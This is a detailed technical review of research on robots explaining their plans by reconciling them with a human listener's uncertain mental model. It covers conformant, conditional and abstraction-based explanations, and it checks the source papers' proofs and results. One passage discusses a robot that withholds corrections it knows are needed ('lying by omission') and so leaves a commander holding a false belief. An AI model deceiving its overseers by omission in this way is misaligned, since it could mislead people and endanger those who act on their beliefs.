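The hospital example gives a small completion set. The robot wants to go through the loading bay, which takes 10 minutes. It doesn't know whether the supervisor thinks the north corridor is open, or whether the supervisor thinks the loading-bay ramp is icy. An annotated model can't express uncertainty about costs, so the ordinary drive up the ramp and the slow drive on ice have to be separate actions, and the ordinary drive requires a ramp free of ice. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the supervisor holding each of the beliefs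 "north corridor open" and "ramp free of ice".

| North corridor | Ramp | Likelihood | Route she expects | Corrections she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | free of ice | 0.49 | north corridor, 6 minutes | rubble |
| open | icy | 0.21 | north corridor, 6 minutes | rubble, no ice |
| blocked | free of ice | 0.21 | loading bay, 10 minutes | none |
| blocked | icy | 0.09 | east wing, 13 minutes | no ice |

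The robustness of an explanation is the total likelihood of the models in which the robot's plan is optimal after the corrections. Saying nothing has a robustness of 0.21. Reporting only the rubble works if she already thinks the ramp is free of ice, so its robustness is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Reporting only that the ice has gone gives 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, and reporting both gives 1.

An explanation with a robustness of 1 is called a conformant explanation. The term comes from planning, where a conformant plan reaches its goal from any of several possible initial states. A conformant explanation guarantees success only if the supervisor's real model is in the completion set. A robot could also accept a lower robustness. This leads towards probabilistic explanations, the subject of *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024).

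A conformant explanation always exists, because the robot can correct everything that might differ from its own model. The explanation never needs more than one correction for each mistake the robot knows about and one for each possible condition. Each new possible condition doubles the number of candidates but adds only one correction to the longest explanation the robot could need.

### Checking two models instead of sixteen

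Sreedharan and colleagues found that two models are enough to test a set of corrections, so there is no need to apply it to all sixteen models and solve a planning problem in each.

The easiest model, Mmax, makes the goal as easy as possible to reach. Its initial state contains all the possible facts, and its actions have all the possible effects that make facts true. It leaves out every possible precondition, every possible effect that makes a fact false, and every possible goal. The hardest model, Mmin, is the opposite in each respect. In the hospital, Mmax has an open north corridor and a ramp free of ice, while Mmin has a blocked corridor and an icy ramp.

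If the robot's plan is optimal in Mmax and works in Mmin, it is optimal in every candidate. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any candidate M and any plan that works in it, and follow the same plan in Mmax. At the start, every fact that is true in M is also true in Mmax. Each action in Mmax requires no more than it does in M, makes at least the same facts true and makes no additional facts false. So after every action, the facts that are true in M are still true in Mmax. Mmax also asks for no more at the end, so the plan works there too.
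2. Every plan that works in M therefore works in Mmax, and the cheapest plan in Mmax costs no more than the cheapest plan in M.
3. By the same reasoning, a plan that works in Mmin works in M. It also costs the same there, because all the candidates agree on the cost of each action.
4. If the robot's plan is the cheapest in Mmax, no plan in M can be cheaper. It also works in M, so it is optimal in M.

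Step 1 fails if an action can require a fact to be false, because the extra facts in Mmax might then prevent the action. The paper's planning language doesn't allow such preconditions. A designer who needs one can add an opposite fact, such as "path collapsed" alongside "path clear".

The test also never rejects a conformant explanation. Mmax and Mmin both belong to the completion set, so if the plan fails in either, the explanation doesn't work for at least one candidate model.

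### Searching for the corrections

The search begins with Mmax and Mmin and no corrections. It tries sets of corrections from smallest to largest, so the explanation it finds is as short as possible. Each correction is applied to both models. The corrected models are the easiest and hardest in the corrected completion set, so the program never has to list the candidates or rebuild the pair. The search stops when the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected Mmax and works in the corrected Mmin.

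In the hospital example, the search first tests giving no explanation. This fails in Mmax, where the north corridor takes only 6 minutes. Reporting the rubble makes the loading bay route optimal in Mmax, but the plan still doesn't work in Mmin, where ice prevents the ordinary drive up the ramp. Reporting that there is no ice fixes the problem in Mmin but leaves the north corridor open in Mmax. Reporting both facts passes the test.

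The paper's pseudocode probably contains a misprint, so anyone implementing the method is better off following the prose. The prose describes a search that considers every condition on which the robot's model differs from Mmin or from Mmax, but the pseudocode adds a condition only if it is missing from both. A robot using the pseudocode would therefore never tell the commander that clearing rubble requires a hand, because this possible precondition is already in Mmin, yet the paper's own explanation includes that statement.

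Most of the computing time goes into checking whether the plan is optimal in Mmax, since each check means solving a planning problem. Checking that the plan works in Mmin only requires following it step by step. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) shows how hard the search is even with one known mental model. Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than those in NP. Solving one means determining whether some choice works against every possible response, in this case whether some set of corrections rules out every shorter plan that the listener might propose.

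Finding an explanation that works for every model in the completion set is not in a harder complexity class than finding one for a single known model. The program still has to find one set of corrections that rules out every lower-cost plan in one model, Mmax, and the additional check in Mmin is quick.

### What the robot tells the commander

For the robot on its way to P5, the search gives three corrections:

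- the robot cannot use its hands;
- clearing a blocked passage requires a usable hand;
- the path from P1 to P9 is not clear.

The explanation needs both statements about hands. If the commander thinks the robot could clear rubble and take a shorter route, hearing that its hands don't work will change her mind only if she also knows that clearing rubble requires a hand. In the example she already knows this, but the robot has to tell her anyway because in some of the sixteen models she doesn't.

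The explanation leaves out the path from P4 to P5, although the robot is also unsure whether she thinks that path is clear. If the explanation is conformant, the plan must be optimal either way.

Some details of the example are inconsistent. In the text, the commander wrongly believes that the path from P1 to P9 is unusable, but the robot corrects her by saying that it isn't clear. If she were wrong, the path would be clear in the robot's model, and the search wouldn't produce this correction because it never moves her model away from the robot's. In a second example in the same paper, she wrongly believes that the path is clear, which fits the correction. The correction about the robot's hands is also labeled "known", which would leave three uncertain conditions and eight candidate models instead of sixteen. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a longer journal article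 by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), repeats both details. They don't affect the method, but a reader can't fully reconstruct the example from the text.

### Asking before explaining

Telling people what they already know can annoy them and, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, may reduce their trust in the robot. One remedy is to penalize corrections of possible conditions, so that the search prefers corrections of mistakes the listener definitely holds. This doesn't help when no explanation of that kind exists, but the robot can then ask questions.

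A conditional explanation is a plan for a conversation in which each step is either a correction or a question about one possible condition, and the steps after a question depend on the answer. The simplest way to make one is to take a conformant explanation and put a question before each correction that might be unnecessary. This reduces the number of corrections but doesn't shorten the conversation, because a question replaces each unnecessary correction and is added before each necessary one.

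The robot saves time only if one answer makes several corrections unnecessary. In the paper's example, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed. This path isn't among the four uncertain conditions. She says yes, and the robot stops because it finds that its plan is now optimal in every remaining model.

The program finds such questions by searching an AND-OR graph with AO*, a standard search method for these graphs. Choosing a correction is an OR choice because the robot needs only one option that leads to success. After a question, the commander might give either answer, so the robot needs a way to continue after both, and the graph represents this as an AND.

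The usual version of AO* would seldom choose a question like the one about the collapsed path. Suppose the full explanation takes three corrections, and the robot can stop after a "yes" but must give all three after a "no". The 2021 article counts one unit for each question or correction. If both branches count in full, asking adds up to 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 units, while explaining straight away takes 3, so the robot never asks.

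Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give less weight to the longer branch. The cost after a question becomes

cost of the shorter branch + γ × cost of the longer branch,

where γ is between 0 and 1. They used γ = 0.4 in their tests. Asking then costs 1 + 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, and the robot asks. With γ = 1 the method is ordinary AO*, and with γ = 0 only the shorter branch counts. The 2021 article adds that for any γ other than 1, the search no longer guarantees an optimal solution.

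Another weakness of the discount is that it ignores how likely each answer is. If q is the probability of a "yes", the conversation takes 1 step with probability q and 4 steps otherwise, an average of 4 − 3q. Asking is therefore worthwhile on average only if q is above 1/3. With γ = 0.4, the robot would ask even if q were 0.1, when the conversation would take 3.7 steps on average instead of 3. A designer could avoid this by weighting each branch by its likelihood, using the probabilities already in the annotated model.

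The wording of the question matters too. A commander who didn't know the path had collapsed would learn it from being asked, "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?" Asking and correcting are separate steps in the search, so a neutral question, such as "Do you think the path is clear?", would fit the search better.

Sreedharan and colleagues raise an ethical problem with these conversations. The robot looks for gaps in the commander's knowledge that let it say less, which they write could count as "lying by omission". They also note that people select among causes when they explain things, and suggest studying the same behaviour in machines.

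Whether the omission does harm depends on what else the commander uses her beliefs for. She may accept the robot's plan while still believing that another path is open. This makes no difference if she only has to approve the plan, but if she then sends a rescue team along that path, the robot's shorter explanation has harmed the team. The formal definition of a good explanation doesn't distinguish these cases, because it covers only whether the robot's plan looks optimal. A minimally complete explanation for a known mental model has the same problem, but a robot that asks questions can learn of a false belief and still choose not to correct it.

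### The anytime version

Both searches can take a long time, so Sreedharan and colleagues also give an anytime method, which finds a usable explanation quickly and can then look for a shorter one. It searches depth-first, following one line of corrections as far as it can before trying others, and makes assumptions about the possible conditions as it goes. When the plan is optimal in every remaining model, the robot asks the listener whether the assumptions were right. If they were, the search returns the explanation. Otherwise it discards the possibilities her answers rule out and continues.

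### Results on test problems

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the three methods on five problems from each of three standard planning domains: Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Logistics (delivering packages) and Rover (collecting samples and images on another planet). For each problem, they removed five conditions at random and treated the result as the listener's real model. They then marked some conditions at random as merely possible, while keeping the real model in the completion set, and gave all the possible conditions equal probability. No people took part, so when a method asked a question, the program looked up the answer in the listener's real model.

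The results for three of the fifteen problems show typical differences between the methods. For the methods that use questions, the table gives the number of questions and then the number of corrections. The anytime figures are for the first explanation found.

| Problem | Conformant | Conditional | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 1 | 6 corrections, 134.84 s | 3 + 5, 140.75 s | 3 + 3, 19.97 s |
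| Logistics 2 | 5 corrections, 61.45 s | 3 + 5, 80.73 s | 3 + 2, 23.09 s |
| Rover 1 | 2 corrections, 3.83 s | 0 + 1, 8.63 s | 0 + 3, 3.24 s |

According to the paper's text, the anytime method is usually much faster but produces longer explanations. The claim about speed holds, since the anytime method was faster than the conformant search on 12 of the 15 problems. Whether its explanations are longer depends on what counts as part of an explanation. In Blocksworld 1 and Logistics 2, it gave fewer corrections than either other method. Across all 15 problems, it gave fewer corrections than the conditional method on seven, the same number on two and more on six.

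The anytime method does worse if questions are counted as well as corrections. It was then longer than the conformant explanation on ten problems, the same length on five and never shorter. The 2021 article, which has ten problems from each domain and three possible conditions in each, states its claim in terms of this total. On 20 of the 30 problems, the anytime method needed more questions and corrections combined than the conformant explanation had corrections.

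The same count also makes conditional explanations look less useful. The 2018 text says they are shorter whenever possible, and they never contained more corrections than the conformant ones. But counting questions as well as corrections, they were longer on ten of the fifteen problems and shorter on two. In Blocksworld 1, the listener would answer three questions to avoid hearing one correction. Asking is worthwhile if answering a question is much less trouble than hearing an unnecessary correction, which tests without people can't establish.

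Even for the two problems where the conditional explanation was shorter, the results are doubtful. In both problems (one is Rover 1), the program asked no questions and gave one correction. A conditional explanation without questions is a conformant explanation, because the robot says the same thing whatever the listener believes. The conformant search should therefore also have found an explanation with one correction, but the paper reports two corrections. The 2021 article repeats these figures without explaining them.

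Sreedharan and colleagues also compared the time needed to compute one conformant explanation with the time needed to compute a separate minimally complete explanation for each candidate model.

| Candidates | Separate explanations | One conformant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.95 s | 11.11 s |
| 4 | 41.71 s | 37.01 s |
| 8 | 195.81 s | 117.26 s |
| 16 | 936.30 s | 291.88 s |

The conformant search was no faster than finding a separate explanation for each candidate when there were two candidates, but it was about 3.2 times as fast with sixteen. This comparison understates the benefit, because the separate explanations would still not include one the robot could safely give. The search still slows down as uncertainty grows, even though it uses two models. Each additional possible condition multiplied the time by 2.5 to 3.3, because the search had more corrections to combine.

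In the 2021 tests, the slowest conformant search took about 29 minutes on a 12-core workstation, while the anytime method always found its first explanation within 30 seconds. A commander in a collapsed building would probably accept an explanation a few sentences longer to avoid a half-hour wait.

In the three-route example, choosing the route that was safe under both models added six minutes to a ten-minute journey. A conformant explanation adds no travel time because the robot's plan stays the same, but it takes extra computing time and more of the listener's attention.

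Neither article measures how much of the listener's attention an explanation takes up. The 2021 article includes experiments with people, but Sreedharan and colleagues left conformant and conditional explanations out of them. They argue that a conformant explanation has the same properties as a minimally complete one and differs only in how well the robot knows the mental model. This isn't convincing, because a conformant explanation, unlike a minimally complete one for the listener's real model, can include things she already knows. Before choosing between telling and asking, a designer would mainly need to find out whether people mind hearing those things.

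### Adding beliefs that nobody holds

In the examples so far, the robot knew which conditions were uncertain and built the candidate models from them. It may instead start with a list of candidates, such as one for each type of user. *Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an earlier paper by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, gives a rule for turning such a list into an annotated model. Conditions in every model on the list become known, and conditions in only some of them become possible.

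The same rule applies to several listeners with different beliefs if we treat them as one listener with an uncertain model. In an example with the commander and a colleague inside the building, three corrections explain the robot's plan to both, although only the colleague needs the one about the path from P4 to P5.

The difficulty is that the annotated model allows every combination of the possible conditions, including ones that were not on the list. Two candidates that differ in two conditions become four candidates, and two that differ in ten become 1,024.

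In the hospital example, suppose the supervisor's beliefs about both the rubble and the ice come from the morning's bulletin, and the probability that she hasn't read it is 0.7. Then only two of the four models in the earlier table are possible. She thinks either that the corridor is open and the ramp free of ice, or that the corridor is blocked and the ramp icy. Giving no explanation works in neither model, so its true robustness is 0 rather than 0.21.

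Here, the error doesn't affect the conformant explanation. The two real candidates happen to be Mmax and Mmin, so the robot has to report both the rubble and the absence of ice anyway. But the error does affect what the robot can learn by asking questions. If the robot knew that only two models were possible, it could ask whether she thinks the north corridor is open and infer from her answer what she thinks about the ice. It can't make that inference with the annotated model.

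In other cases, the added combinations make the explanation longer. Suppose the robot could reach the ward in 8 minutes by lift, but only if the lift were running and the robot had a pass. Neither is true. One possible supervisor thinks the lift is running but knows the robot has no pass. Another thinks the robot has a pass but knows the lift is out of service. If both also know about the rubble and the ramp, they both expect the robot to take the loading bay, so it has nothing to explain.

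The annotated model, however, treats both facts as possible. In Mmax the lift is running and the robot has a pass, so the loading bay isn't optimal, and the robot has to announce that the lift is out of service. The announcement is for a supervisor who believes both facts, and no such supervisor is on the list. Rectangular methods for robust MDPs enlarge their sets in the same way, which is why they guarded against a supervisor who thinks that both doors stick.

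In the example with the commander and her colleague, the easiest model lists the path from P4 to P5 as both clear and collapsed, which neither of them believes. Sreedharan and colleagues say that the reconciliation process will resolve such contradictions, but it can do so only by making corrections, some of which might be unnecessary for any real listener.

If the list of candidates is short, a designer can avoid the problem by keeping the list. The search would apply each set of corrections to every candidate and check whether the plan is optimal in all of them. With two candidates, this means solving two planning problems at each step instead of one. How much time this would save the listener depends on how closely her beliefs are linked, since beliefs from a common source, such as a bulletin or an old map, tend to be right or wrong together.

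### Where the uncertain conditions come from

The method needs an annotated model that someone has already built. In principle, a designer who knew nothing about the listener could mark every condition as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues say in their book that such a general model is unlikely to lead to concise explanations, which makes sense because each possible condition may need its own correction. The earlier paper discusses systems that learn annotated models, but finds none ideal. One, MARSHAL, has to observe plans and ask people direct questions about how actions work, which may be too intrusive for someone working with a robot.

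More recent systems try to infer the listener's beliefs from the conversation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* argues that it is unrealistic to assume an assistive robot knows its user's mental model, because spelling out the whole model would be too much work for the user. Its system gives the user's question and the robot's own models to a large language model, which predicts where the user's and robot's models disagree. This approach doesn't need an annotated model, but it can't guarantee that an explanation will work, because it has no set of candidate models to check the explanation against.

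*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) questions a different assumption, that only the robot should correct the human. It argues that neither is likely to start with a complete model of the task, and proposes a framework in which either can begin reconciling their models in ordinary language. In the rescue example, the commander might be right about the path from P1 to P9, but the search used by Sreedharan and colleagues could not reveal this because it only changes her model to match the robot's.

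The test in Mmax also limits where the method can work, because it requires finding the cost of an optimal plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites conformant explanations as a way to handle an unknown user model, but expresses doubt that explanations need optimal plans. In hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuous change such as a draining battery, optimal planning is undecidable, so no program can carry out the test in every case.

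## A listener of unknown expertise: explanations over levels of detail

A conformant explanation has to make the robot's plan look at least as good as every other plan the listener might think of. The robot has less to explain if the listener asks why it didn't choose a particular plan. In *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (2018), Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati use such questions to explain plans to people of unknown expertise. They assume that the listener's model is a simplified version of the robot's, and that the robot doesn't know how much detail that model leaves out.

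The journal paper *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of a Mars rover that returns to base before driving to a vantage point to observe a sandstorm. A mission operator may only want to hear that the rover has samples to drop off first, while an engineer may prefer to hear that a certain type of motor needs recalibrating every 20 miles.

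The operator's question is contrastive, meaning she asks why the rover is doing one thing and not another. Researchers call the alternative a foil. Here the foil is a plan that works in her model but not in the rover's.

### Dropping facts from a model

The program simplifies a planning model by deleting a chosen set of facts from the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. The result is an abstraction of the original model.

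A cut-down version of the rover example has three facts that the operator might not know about:

- whether the battery is above 75%;
- whether the sample store is full;
- whether the solar panels are switched on.

The rover can take a sample only if its battery is above 75% and its store is empty, and the sample fills the store. It can recharge at the lander, or from its solar cells if the panels are on. At the start, the battery is low, the store is empty and the panels are off.

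Each fact is either in the operator's model or missing from it, so there are 2³ = 8 candidates, which form a lattice. The rover's own model, with all three facts, is at the bottom. The next level up has three models that each lack one fact, and the level above that has three that each lack two. The model at the top has none of the facts, so in that model the rover can take a sample whenever it is at the right site.

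The rover plans to drive to the lander, recharge, drive to the site and take a sample. The operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the site. Her alternative works in the four models that lack the battery fact and fails in the other four, so the rover can conclude that she doesn't know about the battery. It still can't tell whether she knows about the store or the panels. It explains that sampling requires a battery above 75%, that its battery is below that level, and that it can recharge at the lander.

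An engineer might instead suggest driving to the site, charging from the solar cells, and then sampling. The battery fact doesn't rule out this plan, so the rover has to tell her about the panels.

### Why one check is enough

A plan that works in a detailed model also works in a copy that lacks one fact, because the two models agree on every remaining fact after each action, and the copy's actions and goal require nothing new. Dropping facts can therefore add possible plans but never remove any, so an alternative plan that fails in a simple model also fails in every more detailed version of it.

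The rover can use this without knowing the operator's model. It starts from the top model, adds the battery fact and finds that her alternative fails. Once she has heard about the battery, her own model contains that fact and perhaps others, so the alternative fails there too. If the designer removes the top model because nobody is that uninformed, several simplest models may remain, and the rover has to check each one in which her alternative works.

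For conformant explanations, the robot had to test two models, Mmax and Mmin. Here, the top of the lattice replaces Mmax, because any plan that works in a candidate model also works there. The rover's own model replaces Mmin, and its plan already works in that model, so the rover only has to test the top of the lattice. Unlike the argument for Mmax, this argument also holds when actions require a fact to be false, because dropping a fact removes any requirement that it be true or false.

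The check also takes much less computation. The rover only has to follow the operator's alternative step by step, whereas a conformant explanation requires finding the cost of an optimal plan. But the answer covers only the alternatives she has raised. After hearing about the battery, she may well think of the solar cells and ask again. The first answer will still hold, though, because adding facts can't make a failed alternative work.

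The argument depends on how a model treats an action whose preconditions don't hold. In the 2018 paper, such an action has no effect and the plan continues. Suppose the rover tells the engineer only about the panels, and she doesn't know that sampling needs a charged battery. Under the 2018 rule, charging does nothing in her model, but sampling still succeeds, so her alternative plan still works. The rover would have to tell her about the battery too to rule that plan out, which contradicts the paper's claim that a group of facts rules out only what its members rule out individually. The journal version avoids the problem by focusing on models in which a plan can use an action only when its preconditions hold.

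### Finding the cheapest set of facts

Sreedharan and colleagues measure how much explanation a fact requires by counting the changes it makes to the listener's model, so a fact that affects many actions counts as requiring more than one that affects a single action.

If the operator raises several alternatives, the rover has to choose facts that together rule out all of them. Choosing the fewest such facts is the set cover problem, in which each fact "covers" the alternatives it rules out. Deciding whether a given number of facts is enough is NP-complete, but an exact search can still solve small cases by trying smaller sets of facts first.

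A faster greedy method repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per alternative newly ruled out. Suppose the operator suggests two plans: driving to the site and taking two samples in a row, or taking one sample and then charging from the solar cells. With made-up costs, the choices are:

| Fact | Cost | Alternatives it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 5 | both |
| Store | 2 | two samples in a row |
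| Panels | 4 | sample, then charge |

The greedy method first picks the store, which costs 2 per alternative, compared with 2.5 for the battery and 4 for the panels. To rule out the second plan, it then picks the panels, which cost 4, over the battery, which costs 5. The total cost is 6, although the battery alone would have been enough at a cost of 5.

Both papers say that the greedy cost is at most ln k times the lowest possible cost, where k is the largest number of alternatives that any one fact rules out. This can't be right when k is 1, because ln 1 is zero. The standard factor for greedy set cover is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows at about the same rate as ln k. For the two plans above, this factor is 1.5, so the greedy cost could not have exceeded 7.5.

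The designer may also know that some facts are harder to understand than others. For example, a robot that puts away groceries follows simple rules, such as keeping medicines in the medicine cabinet, but its limits on grasping and reaching things are harder to understand. Sreedharan and colleagues let the designer arrange the lattice so that the simple facts come first, and the search then adds a penalty for skipping to a harder one.

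### Results on test problems

Both papers report the same tests on 30 problems from each of five standard planning domains. For each problem, the program randomly chose half of the domain's predicates (types of fact) as ones the listener might not know. It then picked random models from the lattice and used plans that worked in them but not in the real model as the listener's alternatives. The averages for four alternatives per problem were:

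| Domain | Cost of telling everything | Lowest cost | Greedy cost | Exact search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 90.7 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 25.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Rover | 192.8 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 203.8 s | 49.3 s |
| Satellite | 62.7 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 18.7 s | 5.9 s |
| Woodworking | 154.0 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 24.7 s | 12.1 s |
| Sokoban | 220.7 | 136.4 | 141.9 | 8.8 s | 5.2 s |

The greedy explanations had costs 1% to 7% above the minimum and took 40% to 76% less time to find. But with just one alternative, the greedy method was slower than the exact search in three of the five domains, because it first determines what every fact rules out.

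How much an explanation can leave out depends on the domain. In Rover, the smallest explanation contained about 6% of the changes needed to tell the listener everything, but in Satellite it contained 69%. Satellite had less to leave out because it had only four predicates to choose from, compared with twelve in Rover.

These tests can't show whether real listeners have models of this kind, because every alternative came from a model in the lattice.

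### Telling experts what they already know

Although the search starts from the least informed listener, it doesn't tell an expert things she already knows, provided that her model is a true abstraction and her alternatives fail outright. Each fact in the explanation rules out an alternative that she proposed. If she had known that fact, the alternative would have failed in her own model and she wouldn't have proposed it. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the optimal explanation for the top model is also optimal for the listener's real model. The conformant explanations in the search-and-rescue example had no such guarantee.

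The method doesn't need to work out how expert the listener is. A novice and an engineer who ask the same question get the same answer, unless the designer has set up the lattice differently for them. The engineer gets a more technical answer only if she asks a more technical question.

The guarantee fails when the alternative would work but takes too long. Suppose the hospital robot's route through the loading bay takes 10 minutes, and the supervisor suggests a service tunnel that would take 6 minutes in good conditions. A wet floor and a locked door each add 3 minutes, so the tunnel really takes 12. If the supervisor knows about neither, the robot has to mention both, because either one alone raises the tunnel's time to only 9 minutes, which is still faster than the loading bay.

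Another supervisor already knows about the wet floor, so she expects the tunnel to take 9 minutes and only needs to hear about the door. But the robot starts from the top model, where the tunnel takes 6 minutes, and tells her about the floor as well. The explanation is still correct, because dropping facts from a model can only reduce the time a plan takes, but it is longer than she needs. The robot could avoid this by asking how long she thinks the tunnel takes.

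The journal version extends the search to costs like these. It notes that the greedy method no longer applies, because two facts together may rule out an alternative that neither could rule out alone.

### Do people find less detail easier?

The journal version includes an experiment with 28 students at Arizona State University. They played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing. The researchers told them the names of the actions but not what each action did or required. When a player tried something impossible, 14 students saw an explanation with the full model and the other 14 saw one with an abstraction.

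The abstract group finished in 163.5 seconds on average and the full-detail group in 200.9. Their average workload scores on a standard questionnaire were 8.4 and 10.1, with the largest difference in mental demand. Sreedharan and colleagues call the difference between the groups significant but report no statistical test. The program also picked one of the failed preconditions at random instead of searching for the minimal explanation, and it kept the facts from earlier failures when a player failed again.

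In a larger 2025 study, *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati recruited 180 people to read a dialogue in which a traveller asks why a trip to an airport can't be done in an hour. They combined abstraction with three other simplifications: treating chance outcomes as if the planner could choose them, explaining only a subgoal, and leaving out irrelevant actions. Each of six groups of 30 read a different version of the dialogue. The researchers excluded people who ran out of time or failed a check question.

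| Version | Correct answers | Average time for a correct answer | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 22 of 27 | 238 s | 85% |
| All except abstraction | 20 of 24 | 300 s | 67% |
| Original model | 18 of 21 | 394 s | 90% |

People who answered correctly were much faster with the simplified model, and abstraction seems to account for part of the gain. Sreedharan and colleagues also say that the original model led to far fewer correct answers, which is true of the raw counts, but among the people they kept, the share of correct answers was slightly higher with the original model (86% against 81%). The original model may have caused more people to run out of time, but the reported counts don't separate them from those who failed the check. Readers were most satisfied with the original model, even though it took them longest.

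Neither experiment varied the participants' expertise. The 2025 study assumes that the listener starts with no knowledge of the model, so it tests whether simple explanations are easier to use but doesn't test whether one explanation can suit both a novice and an expert.

### When the listener is wrong, not just uninformed

People seem to simplify when they explain plans. Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people why certain restrictions made a plan worse or impossible (*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, 2026). Of the 160 explanations participants gave, 94% corresponded to abstractions, meaning they pointed to a requirement, duration or other detail that one could remove from the problem.

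However, some of the participants' explanations were wrong. In one task, a satellite needed longer when it had to use a second camera. Many participants blamed the time spent switching the cameras on and off and calibrating them, but the satellite could do these steps in parallel with others, so they didn't cause the delay. If the participants thought that the steps had to happen one after another, their model had a restriction that the real one lacked. Their model then couldn't be an abstraction of the real one, because dropping facts only removes restrictions.

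The 2018 paper left false beliefs for later work, and the journal version extends the method to them. Suppose an engineer knows that sampling requires a battery above 75% but wrongly thinks that the battery is full. Her model isn't in the lattice, because it gives the battery fact the wrong starting value. The rover still finds its explanation in the usual way, but the top model it starts from now lacks every fact in the rover's model, since she could be wrong about any of them. It then tells her everything about the battery, including its current level and which actions need, charge or drain it.

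Her beliefs about the battery are now correct, whatever else she believes. If we dropped all her other facts, true or false, we would be left with the top model plus the battery fact. Her alternative fails in that model, so it also fails in her fuller one. The rover therefore doesn't need to know her model, as long as her model contains no facts that the rover's lacks.

The disadvantage is that the explanation is longer. The engineer only needed to hear that the battery was low, but the rover has to tell her the rest because a different listener might believe, for example, that driving downhill charges the battery. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can be much larger than ones that correct individual statements, and that the listener may already know much of what they contain.

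Ruling out her alternative also doesn't guarantee that she will accept the rover's plan. If she wrongly thinks the lander's charger is broken, she will still expect the plan to fail after hearing about the panels. This can't happen if her model is a true abstraction, because the rover's plan always works in one. The journal version treats "How can you do that when its precondition isn't met?" as a separate question, which the rover answers by introducing the facts about that precondition.

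Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test the extension separately, because it uses the same search as before. That is a reasonable argument about computing time, but it doesn't show whether people with false beliefs would understand the explanations and change their minds.

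## Explanations that succeed with a stated probability

The rover's explanations and the conformant explanations before them had to work for every listener the robot considered possible. A robot could also say less and accept some chance of failure. For planning models, robustness measures that chance. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in September 2025, Vasileiou, Yeoh, Previti and Son model the listener as having degrees of belief, while treating the robot's own model as certain. Their framework covers any problem expressible in propositional logic, including planning and scheduling.

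### Four possible worlds

In logic, a possible world is one way of assigning true or false to each basic statement. A knowledge base is a set of statements taken as true. It entails another statement if that statement is true in every possible world where all the statements in the knowledge base are true.

Suppose the hospital robot has to explain why the loading bay is the best route. Its knowledge base contains the fact "rubble blocks the north corridor" and the rule "if rubble blocks the north corridor, the loading bay is the best route". Rubble may or may not block the corridor, and the loading bay may or may not be the best route, so there are four possible worlds. The fact and the rule are both true in only one of them. The loading bay is the best route in that world, so the knowledge base entails that it is the best route.

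The supervisor is less sure, and her model is a belief base that gives each statement a weight. The probability of a world is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the statements that are true in it. An abstract example from Vasileiou and colleagues fits the hospital if the rubble has a weight of 1 and the rule has a weight of 2. The rule counts as true whenever there is no rubble.

| Rubble? | Loading bay best? | Total weight | Probability |
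|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3 | 0.53 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.07 |
| no | yes | 2 | 0.20 |
| no | no | 2 | 0.20 |

Her belief that the loading bay is best is 0.53 + 0.20 = 0.73. If the robot mentions only the rubble, the first two rows remain and her belief rises to 0.53/(0.53 + 0.07), or 0.88. If it states only the rule, the second row drops out and her belief rises to 0.79. If it states both, only the first row remains and her belief is 1.

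### Explanatory gain and power

The explanatory gain of an explanation ε for a statement φ measures how much it raises the listener's belief:

G(ε, φ) = log₂ [P(φ | ε) / P(φ)]

Gain is highest when the explanation entails φ, however implausible the listener finds the explanation itself. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore also define explanatory power, adapting a measure by the statistician I. J. Good:

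EP(ε, φ) = G(ε, φ) + γP(ε),

where the designer chooses γ between 0 and 1, and P(ε) is the probability that the listener gave the explanation before hearing it.

| Explanation | Belief afterwards | Gain | P(ε) | Power at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Rule | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Both | 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The rubble has more than twice the gain of the rule, but at γ = 0.5 they have nearly the same power because the supervisor already finds the rule plausible. If γ is above about 0.87, the rule alone has the highest power of the three explanations. The robot would then tell her something she mostly believes and leave her belief in its route at 0.79, so a designer who wants to change her mind should keep γ low.

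Some explanations also require the listener to give up a belief. Suppose the supervisor has no view about the loading bay, but she thinks the north wing is open to visitors and that an open wing has no rubble. With a weight of 2 on each belief, she gives the robot's two statements a joint probability of 0.096. The robot should add that her assumption about open wings is wrong, because doing so raises the joint probability to 0.5.

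For such cases the gain has a second term, the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities. The total here is log₂(1/0.5) + log₂(0.5/0.096), or about 3.4. The preprint's version of power then adds γ times the sum of two probabilities, that of the new statements and that of the belief she must drop. This is odd, because an explanation scores higher the more firmly she holds the belief she must drop.

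### Whose uncertainty is it?

Vasileiou and colleagues give two reasons for using probabilities. The robot may not know what the listener believes, and the listener may be unsure herself. Their formulas are the same for both cases, but an explanation can have different effects in each.

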